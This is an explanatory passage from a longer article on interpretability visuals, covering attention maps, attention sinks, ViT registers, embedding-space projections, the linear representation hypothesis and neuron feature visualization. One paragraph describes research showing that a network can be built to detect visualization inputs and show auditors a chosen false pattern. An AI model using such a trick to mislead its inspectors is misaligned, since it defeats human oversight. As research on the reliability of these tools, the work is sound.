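Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, using the same kind of LSTM. They objected that the search treated each review separately and ignored whether any trained attention layer could produce the weights it found. An average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens and the model's answer is one number, so many weightings can be expected to lead to the same answer. They therefore trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention weights.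 This worked on all four datasets they kept, so the original finding held, but in a weaker form, because the weights could not move as far from the originals for the same loss in accuracy.

They also tested the weights in a much simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the imitator's weights were a true alternative, they should have helped that network as much as the originals did. The F1 scores below combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of cases found.

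| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitator | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on anaemia, the imitator's weights were far worse than the original ones. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter, but this falls short of explaining a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, from faithful ones, which match what the model computes. They accept that their results should worry anyone who treats attention weights as the only faithful explanation. On two news datasets, equal weights did almost as well as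 learned ones (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so attention could explain little there.

Neither study tested a transformer, and the results apply to transformers only in part. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM caused their result, because it mixes each word with its neighbours before the attention layer assigns any weights. Transformers also mix words. After a few layers the stream at "Tower" contains information about "Eiffel", so a thick line to "Tower" may stand for information that came from "Eiffel". But a transformer, unlike an LSTM, can move information between words only through attention. Equal weights lowered the LSTM's score on full film reviews only from 0.902 to 0.879, whereas equal weights in every head would very probably ruin a transformer. Attention as a whole clearly matters to a transformer's output, even if no single map explains that output.

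*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides of the dispute relied mainly on experiments, with little theory. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal case against attention weights as explanations in transformers is mistaken. They isolate a part of the attention matrix, which they call "efficient attention", and show that it has a causal role in predicting the output on language tasks that require context.

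### Why weight is not influence

A simpler problem needs no experiment. What a head adds to the stream at position i is a weighted sum,

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the value vector after the head's output matrix has brought it to the width of the stream. An attention map shows α and leaves out f(x). Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed drawing the size of the whole product. They measured it by the vector's norm, or geometric length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

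Suppose the vector at "Eiffel" has a norm of 0.1 and the vector at "The" has a norm of 5. With the weights from before, "Eiffel" contributes 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.067 and "The" contributes 0.09 × 5 = 0.45. The map shows a thick line to "Eiffel" and a faint one to "The", though "The" contributes nearly seven times as much.

In real models, a token can get a large attention weight and still contribute little. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives remarkably large weights to the separator token that marks the end of each passage in its input. Kobayashi and colleagues fed 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs through a smaller BERT and found that the separator contributed little, because the heads that gave it high weights tended to give it short vectors. The correlation between the token's weight and its vector length was −0.69. A head with no useful information to move can apparently put its weight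 on the separator and add almost nothing to the stream.

The correction also made the maps more accurate. In a German-to-English translation model, one can guess which German word an English word translates by picking the German word with the highest attention weight. In the best layer, these guesses had an error rate of 29.8%. Picking the word with the largest product of weight and vector reduced the rate to 25.0%, which was better than one standard alignment program (28.4%) and worse than another (21.0%).

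Even the norm measures only the size of each contribution before they are added together. Two large contributions in opposite directions can cancel, and later layers may not use what a head adds. Researchers have to change a link and watch the output to find out whether it matters for the answer. An attention map can help them choose which of several hundred heads to test first.

### Attention sinks

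In many language models, a large share of the lines in an attention map run to the first token, whatever that token is. Vig noticed this in GPT-2 and thought it was probably "null attention". Researchers now call such tokens attention sinks. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which dates to 2023 work by Xiao and colleagues. Softmax forces the weights to add up to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no earlier word is a good match. The first token tends to receive this weight because every later position can draw on it.

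If the first token has a score of 5 and four other tokens have scores of 0, the first token gets a weight of 148/152, or 0.97, since e^5 is about 148. But if that token's value vector is very short, the head adds almost nothing, so readers are wrong to take the thickest line on the map as a sign that the model relies on the first word.

One remedy for attention sinks is to add a constant to the denominator of softmax, as Miller proposed in 2023. If three tokens all have a score of −5, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33. With 1 added to the denominator, each gets less than 0.01, and no token has to take the leftover weight. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) lists other remedies, such as gates that regulate a head's output. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that deleting the start token can do substantial damage to finished models that have learned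 to rely on it, and examines removing the heads that specialize in sinks instead.

Researchers have also made progress on what causes attention sinks. Sinks occur together with "massive activations", a few extremely large numbers in the stream at the sink token, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that these appear abruptly in one layer. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that transformers need a sink for some tasks in which the right output depends on a trigger. Other designs depend on sinks less. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* reports that in language models that fill in a masked text over many rounds, the sinks move or vanish between rounds, and blocking the strongest ones does little harm.

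### Bright patches in empty backgrounds

Attention maps can also be misleading in vision transformers. DINO, a 2021 image network that learned without labels, became known for attention maps that neatly picked out the objects in a photograph. Its larger successor, DINOv2, performed better on most tasks, but its maps had bright spots in odd places, such as a plain background. If one of these spots appeared in the empty sky in a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, a viewer might conclude that the model uses that patch of sky to recognize the tower.

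Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced the spots to about 2% of the patches, whose final embeddings had roughly ten times the usual norm. These patches closely resembled their neighbours, so the model could discard their content with little loss. The team then trained simple classifiers on single patch embeddings. The classifiers identified a patch's position in the image 42% of the time for ordinary patches and 23% for high-norm ones. But they identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79% of the time from a high-norm patch and only 17% from an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

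"Vision Transformers Need Registers" added a few extra tokens, called registers, to the model's input, trained the model with them, and discarded them at the output. This gave the model somewhere else to store information, and the bright patches in its attention maps disappeared. A method that finds objects from DINOv2's internal features improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on one benchmark, but did slightly worse with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

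Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) showed in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that clean attention maps are possible without the expense of retraining a large model. In OpenCLIP, they found that fewer than ten neurons in one MLP layer seemed to produce the bright patches. They could move the patches anywhere in the image, even into the shape of a heart, by changing these neurons' activations. Moving the patches into an extra, untrained token produced clean maps. When they set the neurons to zero instead, accuracy on a standard image test dropped by about 20%. The model needs the information in the bright patches, but the position of a patch is a poor guide to which parts of the picture matter to the model's output.

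A replication by Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed that registers clean up the maps but corrected other earlier claims. It found that smaller models can have high-norm patches too, and that in one version of DINOv2, some patches that were bright on the attention map had ordinary norms. It leaves open why training produces these patches.

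### Prompt words on a generated image

In an image generator, attention links words in the prompt to places in the picture, so it can be used to draw a map for each word. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) does this for Stable Diffusion. Its method, DAAM, enlarges each head's grid of weights for a word to the size of the image, then adds up the grids over all heads, layers and denoising steps. For the prompt "monkey with hat walking", this gives separate heat maps for "monkey", "hat" and "walking".

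To check the maps, the team generated 200 images, half from real captions and half from captions with the nouns swapped around, and outlined by hand the object that each noun referred to. They cut each heat map off at 40% of its maximum and compared it with the outline. The score was the area the two shared divided by the total area they covered. On common objects from the real captions, DAAM scored 64.8%. The best system trained to outline those objects scored 84.0%, and the best one without such training scored 35.8%, though DAAM had the advantage of using the prompt. The team also had people rate maps for a wider range of words. Excluding words that a rater found too abstract, the maps for adjectives, verbs and nouns were rated about "good", and those for numbers and adverbs closer to "fair".

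These tests show that the maps are plausible, but a map could cover the giraffe perfectly without showing how the word "giraffe" affected the image. Tang and colleagues came closer to testing a word's effect with the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed". The map for "rusty" spread far beyond the shovel, and the shed did not look clean. When they replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden" and held the layout fixed, the shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel. This map is much better evidence because it fits with what happened when they changed the word, though they tested only a few examples.

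Adding up the maps from all heads and steps also hides the differences between them. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) selects heads by their relevance to a concept, and *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) lets users compare the words' maps step by step.

### Heat maps from a network that has learned nothing

People judge most heat maps by whether the highlighted area makes sense to them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this is unreliable. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered for a network's answer. Most methods compute them from gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes as each pixel changes, so they don't need attention.

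"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested explanation maps by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change completely. Maps from plain gradients did change. Maps from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same, and still showed a crisp outline of a bird when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without any learning. A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

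*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes these checks depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network, so its maps can depend on the model. But when a picture contains a single bird, almost any method will outline the bird, and the outline doesn't show whether the network learned anything.

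Adebayo's team did not test attention maps. These maps would probably change if someone randomized the model's parameters, since they come directly from its learned queries and keys. But a map could pass this test and still be misleading. BERT learns to put large attention weights on the separator token, and a map of those weights greatly exaggerates what the token contributes.

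## Two-dimensional maps of embedding space

Attention maps leave out the lists of numbers that attention moves between words. Another kind of picture draws each list as a point. Just as two numbers give a position on a sheet of paper, the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, give a position in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Words with related meanings tend to lie close together in this space, so a map of it should show what the model treats as similar. Most of the problems with these maps come from reducing the space to two dimensions.

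### Arithmetic with words

The best-known evidence that a word's position in embedding space reflects its meaning came from word2vec, a 2013 program that gave every word one fixed list of numbers. When its developers subtracted the list for "man" from the list for "king" and added the list for "woman", the closest word to the result was "queen".

The usual scoring rule helps a lot because it excludes the three words in the question as answers. Suppose "king" is at (10, 2), "queen" at (9, 4), "man" at (2, 1) and "woman" at (2, 2). The sum is (10, 3), which is 1.0 from "king" and 1.4 from "queen", so without the rule the answer would be "king". The same often happens with real word lists, because "man" and "woman" occur in similar sentences and so have similar lists, and swapping one for the other hardly moves the point.

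Success also depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar program, GloVe, scored 75% on one set of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis applies the same idea to the inside of language models: a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that people use the name for three different claims:

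- **Subspace:** "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and all similar differences point the same way.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe, which multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds up the results, can measure the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations changes this concept and no other, for example by switching the output from English to French.

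If γ(y) is the unembedding list for a word y, the subspace claim means that a single list g satisfies

$$\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})=\alpha\,g$$

and likewise for every other such pair, each with its own positive α. The measurement claim then follows. If λ is the stream at the last position, the logit of a word is λ · γ(y), so

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})}=\lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)=\alpha\,\lambda\cdot g$$

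Park and colleagues proved a matching result for interventions. In Llama-2, they found shared directions for concepts such as gender, plurals and translation, but not for the relation between a part and its whole.

They also showed that training does not determine the distances between words. The probabilities depend only on the dot products λ · γ(y), which stay the same if you multiply the first number in every γ by 10 and divide the first number in every λ by 10. If three words are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is nearest to the first. After the change, the second is at (10, 0), so the third is nearer. The model's predictions are identical, but a map of its words would look different. Park and colleagues propose measuring distance so that concepts that can vary independently are at right angles, though this still does not fully determine the distances.

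### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and plots each point by its position along the two. This can shrink the distances between points but never increase them. Points that are far apart on the map are therefore far apart in the full space, but points that nearly coincide on the map may differ greatly in a direction that PCA left out.

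The other two common methods try to keep neighbours together and largely give up on long distances. t-SNE, from 2008, converts the distances d from each point i into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

Nearby points get large shares and distant ones almost nothing. The program chooses the width σ separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. Users set this number, called the perplexity, usually to between 5 and 50. The program then moves the points on the plane until shares computed in a similar way from distances on the map match the originals as closely as possible.

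UMAP, from 2018, links each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default. It then pulls linked points together on the plane and pushes others apart. The minimum distance setting controls how tightly points can pack together.

### Why no flat map can be accurate

Some arrangements of points cannot be drawn on paper with their distances preserved. Three points can all be 1 apart if they form an equilateral triangle, but a fourth cannot be 1 away from each of them. The only point on the page equally far from all three corners is the centre, which is 0.58 from each.

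The error has a minimum size, because any four points in a plane include three that form an angle of at least 90°. If the four are the corners of a quadrilateral, its angles add up to 360°, so at least one is 90° or more. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, the three angles around it add up to 360°, so at least one is 120° or more. By Pythagoras, the side opposite such an angle is at least √2 times the shorter of the two sides that form it. The largest distance on the map is therefore at least √2 (about 1.41) times the smallest, and for a square the ratio is exactly √2.

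It gets worse with more points. Let the smallest distance on a map of n points be 1 and the largest D, and draw a disc of radius ½ around each point. The discs do not overlap, so they cover an area of nπ/4. No two places in them are more than D + 1 apart, and the largest flat shape with that property is a circle of area π(D + 1)²/4. Hence

$$n\le (D+1)^2,\qquad D\ge\sqrt{n}-1$$

For 1,000 points that are all equally far apart, some distances on the map must be about 31 times as large as others.

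Real embeddings can come close to this case. Perpendicular vectors of equal length are all the same distance apart, and a 4,096-dimensional space has room for 4,096 of them. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) explains that, under the superposition hypothesis, models use many almost perpendicular directions.

Timm avoided flattening the embeddings by drawing each 20-number embedding as a stack of five boxes, where four numbers set the height, width, depth and colour of each box. Words for tastes have visibly similar stacks. For Llama-3.1-8B, each stack would need 1,024 boxes.

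### Clusters made by the settings

The formula for t-SNE shows why the size of a cluster on the map means little. Suppose one group of 200 points is an exact copy of another, magnified ten times, and the two groups are very far apart. To reach the same perplexity, the program makes every σ in the magnified group ten times as large. The ratio d/σ, and therefore every share, is then the same in both groups, so t-SNE has no information about which group is larger. Moving the groups twice as far apart changes nothing either, because the shares between them were already practically zero.

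Even the groups on a map may not be real. At a very low perplexity, t-SNE breaks a single cloud of random points into clumps because only a few neighbours hold each point in place. UMAP can do the same when set to use very few neighbours, and a small minimum distance makes every clump look denser. An interesting cluster is worth checking by changing the settings, rerunning the program from another random start, and looking up its points' nearest neighbours in the full space.

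### Days of the week on a circle

A shape on a map is much better evidence if an intervention confirms it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into entries from a learned dictionary, to search for groups of related features. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, PCA plots of one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months formed another circle. The circles usually appeared in the second and third PCA directions, because the first reflected how strongly the feature was active. A standard map of the first two directions would therefore have missed them.

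The team then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems, against 31 for Mistral. Finding a circle in a model therefore doesn't show that the model can use it.

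In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds ordinary numbers rather than moving round the circle like a clock hand. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. The same 28 neurons in one layer do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from month problems into ordinary sums, the model produced the expected number (14, or sometimes 114) in over 60% of cases and never a month. This is compatible with the earlier intervention, which changed the day the model started from and did not test how it added.

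The circle may also be less continuous than it looks. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, about as much as phrases like "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, with nothing meaningful between them. They caution that days come in only seven values, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

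### A curve that tracks line length

Many documents have a fixed line width, so a model predicting their text has to work out when the next word will no longer fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The researchers averaged the model's activations at each character position in a line, from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and it takes six PCA directions to capture 95% of their variation.

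Deleting those six dimensions did serious damage only where the next token was a line break. For a line of 42 characters, the team also swapped in the average activations for other character counts, which changed whether the model broke the line before the word "aluminum".

A curve in several dimensions suits this task better than a straight line because it keeps the vectors at a similar length and still separates neighbouring positions. With 150 positions evenly spaced on a straight line, either the numbers at the far end would be huge or neighbouring positions would be too close to tell apart. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current position so that it lines up, at a small offset, with a similar curve for the width of the previous line. Query and key then match best when the line is nearly full.

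A linear probe could still predict the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. So a successful linear probe is weak evidence that a model stores a quantity along a line.

### Is every concept a straight direction?

These cases refute the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that every feature is a single direction. The weak version, that some features are, is safe but hard to test. Lee and colleagues point out that no single counterexample can refute it, and that results depend on how researchers define the feature. For example, in a model trained on the board game Othello, probes identified black and white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours".

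In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researcher Chris Olah argues that a representation is linear if features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, even if its shape isn't straight. A circle can meet both conditions, with each day as a spoke from the centre. The results of Gupta and colleagues fit this account well. As prompts expressed more doubt about the day, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke rather than around the circle towards the other day.

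Lee and colleagues give one case that is harder to accommodate, a recurrent network (not a transformer) that stores a token's position in concentric layers, so that scaling a list of numbers would change its meaning. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that "linear representation hypothesis" covers a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

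### Do different models make the same map?

Each model has its own coordinates, but two models can still place the same things close together. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the main evidence is that models' representations become more similar as the models get better at other tasks.

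One way to measure this is to give 1,000 photographs to an image model and their captions to a language model, then list each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. If the two lists share three neighbours on average, the score is 0.3. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Other measures are easier to inflate. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that global measures, which compare the whole arrangement at once, give unrelated models a positive score that grows with the models' width. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which is more likely to be high by chance in deeper models. Two 40-layer models have 1,600 pairs, while two 12-layer models have 144. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which items belong together and counting only similarity above the shuffled level,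 and the global convergence largely disappeared. Models still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between them differed. This shared neighbour structure is close to what t-SNE and UMAP try to preserve.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612), so much of the similarity must come from the architecture. But it used a global measure, so the finding is weak evidence about shared neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the contrast between local and global measures is hard to interpret because they also differ in what they compare. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, likewise attribute much of the disagreement to different criteria for alignment.

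A philosophical objection would remain even if everyone used the same measure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures are not enough to show that models represent the same reality, since the models may have learned the same spurious correlations.

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun proved a version of the hypothesis for JEPAs, models that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. Henry (2026), in *Three Ideas and a Black Box*, explains that separately trained JEPAs learn the same representation up to a rotation if their training pairs show the same scene in two ways, such as a picture and its caption. Ordinary language models don't meet this condition, because they predict one part of a document from another. In the experiments, the representations of a text JEPA with 109 million parameters matched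 those of image models more closely than did those of any language model tested, including one with 72 billion parameters. Since a rotation preserves distances, models covered by the theorem agree on how far apart items are as well as on which items are neighbours.

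## Pictures of single neurons, from the cat-and-car neuron to the 2026 audits

A map of embedding space shows which inputs a model treats as similar, but not which parts of the model detect the similarity. Many researchers have looked for those parts among single neurons. If every neuron responded to one recognizable thing, people could explain a network by labelling its neurons one at a time. Researchers first tried this with pictures. Many gave up on labelling neurons in the early 2020s, and some returned to it in 2026, using AI agents to write the labels.

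### Drawing what a neuron responds to

The simplest way to label a neuron in an image network is to collect the photographs that activate it most. But if they all show dogs on grass, the neuron could be responding to the dogs, their fur or the grass. Feature visualization tries to settle this by making a picture from scratch that contains whatever the neuron responds to and, ideally, nothing else.

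A program starts with a grey or noisy image x and computes the neuron's activation a. It then finds, for each pixel, how steeply the activation rises as the pixel gets brighter, and shifts every pixel a little way uphill:

$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

Training uses the same kind of step to change the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

A neuron that covers three pixels in a row might have the activation −x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃. On an even grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the activation is 0. The slopes are −1, 2 and −1, so a step with η = 0.1 changes the image to (0.4, 0.7, 0.4) and raises the activation to 0.6. After five steps, with the pixels limited to between 0 and 1, the image is (0, 1, 0) and the activation is 2. The picture shows a bright pixel between two dark ones, which is what this neuron detects.

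In a deep network, the same procedure usually produces an image like television static, which activates the neuron strongly but means nothing to a viewer. To avoid this, the program can penalize large differences between neighbouring pixels. It can also shift, rotate and resize the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used such methods to picture neurons in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014. The pictures showed edges and textures for neurons in early layers, and parts of objects or whole objects for neurons in later layers.

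The picture depends on the network's training photographs as well as the constraints. InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet, which has a great many photographs of cats and dogs. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网, in *推翻一切！* ("Overturning everything!"), explains that the program takes shortcuts to the highest activation, so whiskers and fur can appear in the picture of a neuron that has nothing to do with animals.

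### Photographs work at least as well

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether the pictures help people predict what activates a unit. Participants studied reference images for a unit of InceptionV1 and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. With synthetic pictures as references, they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs that activated the unit, which the team had included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time and were also faster and more confident. When participants saw only one reference image, they were right 65% of the time with a synthetic picture and 73% with a photograph.

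Synthetic pictures also had no substantial advantage over other reference images in showing people what causes the activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann and colleagues made two copies of a photograph, covered a different part of each with a square, and asked people which square changed the activation more. People got 60% right without reference images, 68% with synthetic ones, and 66% to 67% with other kinds, including plain photographs.

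Someone can also alter a network to make its pictures misleading. For *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues added a small circuit to a network that could tell photographs from images the visualization program was optimizing. For photographs, the circuit passed on the normal activation, so the network worked as before. For the other images, it passed on a different signal that steered the program to an unrelated pattern the researchers had chosen. A developer could use the same method to deceive an outside auditor. Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process synthetic images very differently from photographs. This is a worse problem, because it means a picture may be a poor guide to what a neuron does with real input even when nobody has tampered with the network.

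### The cat-and-car neuron

Neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 responds strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Many such neurons would make labeling difficult. If 4e:55 is active, the picture may contain a cat or a car, and one has to look at other neurons to find out which.

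*Zoom In* also described a circuit that seemed to explain why polysemantic neurons exist. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal appeared to spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was saving neurons by using the same ones for cars and dogs.

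Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In one small model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In 2023, Cammarata and others at OpenAI had GPT-4 read passages that activated neurons in GPT-2, write an explanation for each neuron, and predict the neuron's activations from the explanation. By the team's most lenient measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. The same year, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0.

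### Five features in two dimensions

The superposition hypothesis could explain why one neuron responds to both cats and cars. If each neuron stood for one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post for general readers, points out. A network could represent more by giving each concept its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. Elhage and others at Anthropic and Harvard showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn to do this under some conditions.

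Their model receives a list x, which holds the strength of each feature in the input. It compresses the list to a shorter one, h, and then tries to restore the original:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

ReLU is the max(0, z) operation from the MLP. With five features and two numbers in h, each column of W is an arrow in a plane. Suppose the five arrows have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so that neighbours are 72° apart. The overlap between two features is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the other pairs. With a bias b of −0.31 for every feature, the model works like this:

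| Feature | Only 1 present: sum | Output | 1 and 3 present: sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is present, the bias and the ReLU remove all the interference, so the model outputs only feature 1, at 0.69. Making the arrows 20% longer and setting the bias to −0.45 would raise that output to 1. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the model outputs neither of them and instead outputs feature 2, which isn't present.

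This arrangement works better when features rarely occur together. If each of the five is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about one input in 1,000. If each is present in 30% of inputs, that rises to 47%. The trained models learned the pentagon when features were rare enough, but when features were common, they represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest.

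Suppose a researcher examines only the first number in h, and the arrow for feature 1 lies along that axis. The number is 1 for feature 1 and 0.31 for features 2 and 5, so the researcher finds a "neuron" that responds to three unrelated things. We should therefore expect polysemantic neurons under superposition.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, though. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* objects that researchers often treat the two as the same thing. For example, two neurons could represent two features with arrows at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds equally to both features, so it is polysemantic, but the features are at right angles and there is enough space for both. The cat-and-car neuron could therefore be polysemantic for a reason other than superposition, or it could be responding to a single thing that nobody had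 thought of.

For several years, most interpretability researchers accepted superposition as the likely explanation. Many tried to recover the overlapping features with sparse autoencoders, which learn a larger dictionary of features.

### A V shape common to cats and cars

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who had moved to the interpretability startup Goodfire, argued that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal 26,000-word essay that he presents as a working hypothesis, claims that faults in InceptionV1's architecture made its later layers messy, and that weak tools made them look messier than they were.

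To study neuron 4e:55, Cammarata changed the visualization program's settings so that its images activated the network much as real photographs do. He also looked at what suppresses the neuron. According to 雷峰网, fox faces, flames and the spreading jets of a fireboat activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it. Cammarata concludes that the neuron detects a sharp V shape, which cat faces and the fronts of some cars share.

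Cammarata reinterprets the car-and-dog circuit in a similar way. As 雷峰网 describes it, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. The visualization program drew dogs because the training photographs contained so many of them. The original reading assumed that later neurons recover the car signal from the dog neurons, but Cammarata found no neuron that reads out the combination. *Zoom In* showed only one such circuit, and he knows of no other published example.

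To test the effect of architecture, Cammarata trained InceptionV1 and a modern network, ConvNeXt, on the same data and at similar sizes. ConvNeXt has residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input. He had once found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, but he now considers 99% to 100% of those in ConvNeXt's last layer easy to interpret. ConvNeXt remained broadly interpretable when he varied its size by a factor of 300. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

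The contrast is impressive, but it relies on the judgement of people who were looking for a theme in each neuron. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports an earlier test with outside participants, who saw reference images for 767 units from nine networks and had to predict which new image would activate each unit. In that test, however, none of the eight later networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. The two results may be compatible, since Cammarata's comparison concerns the last layer and used better tools. Running the same test on his networks would be an easy way to find out.

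Cammarata also shrank one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. He reasoned that if networks pack unrelated features together to save space, this one should too. Instead, 雷峰网 reports, the ten neurons became broader versions of the old ones. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because the toy model predicts superposition only for features that are rarely present, and curves occur in almost every photograph.

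### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

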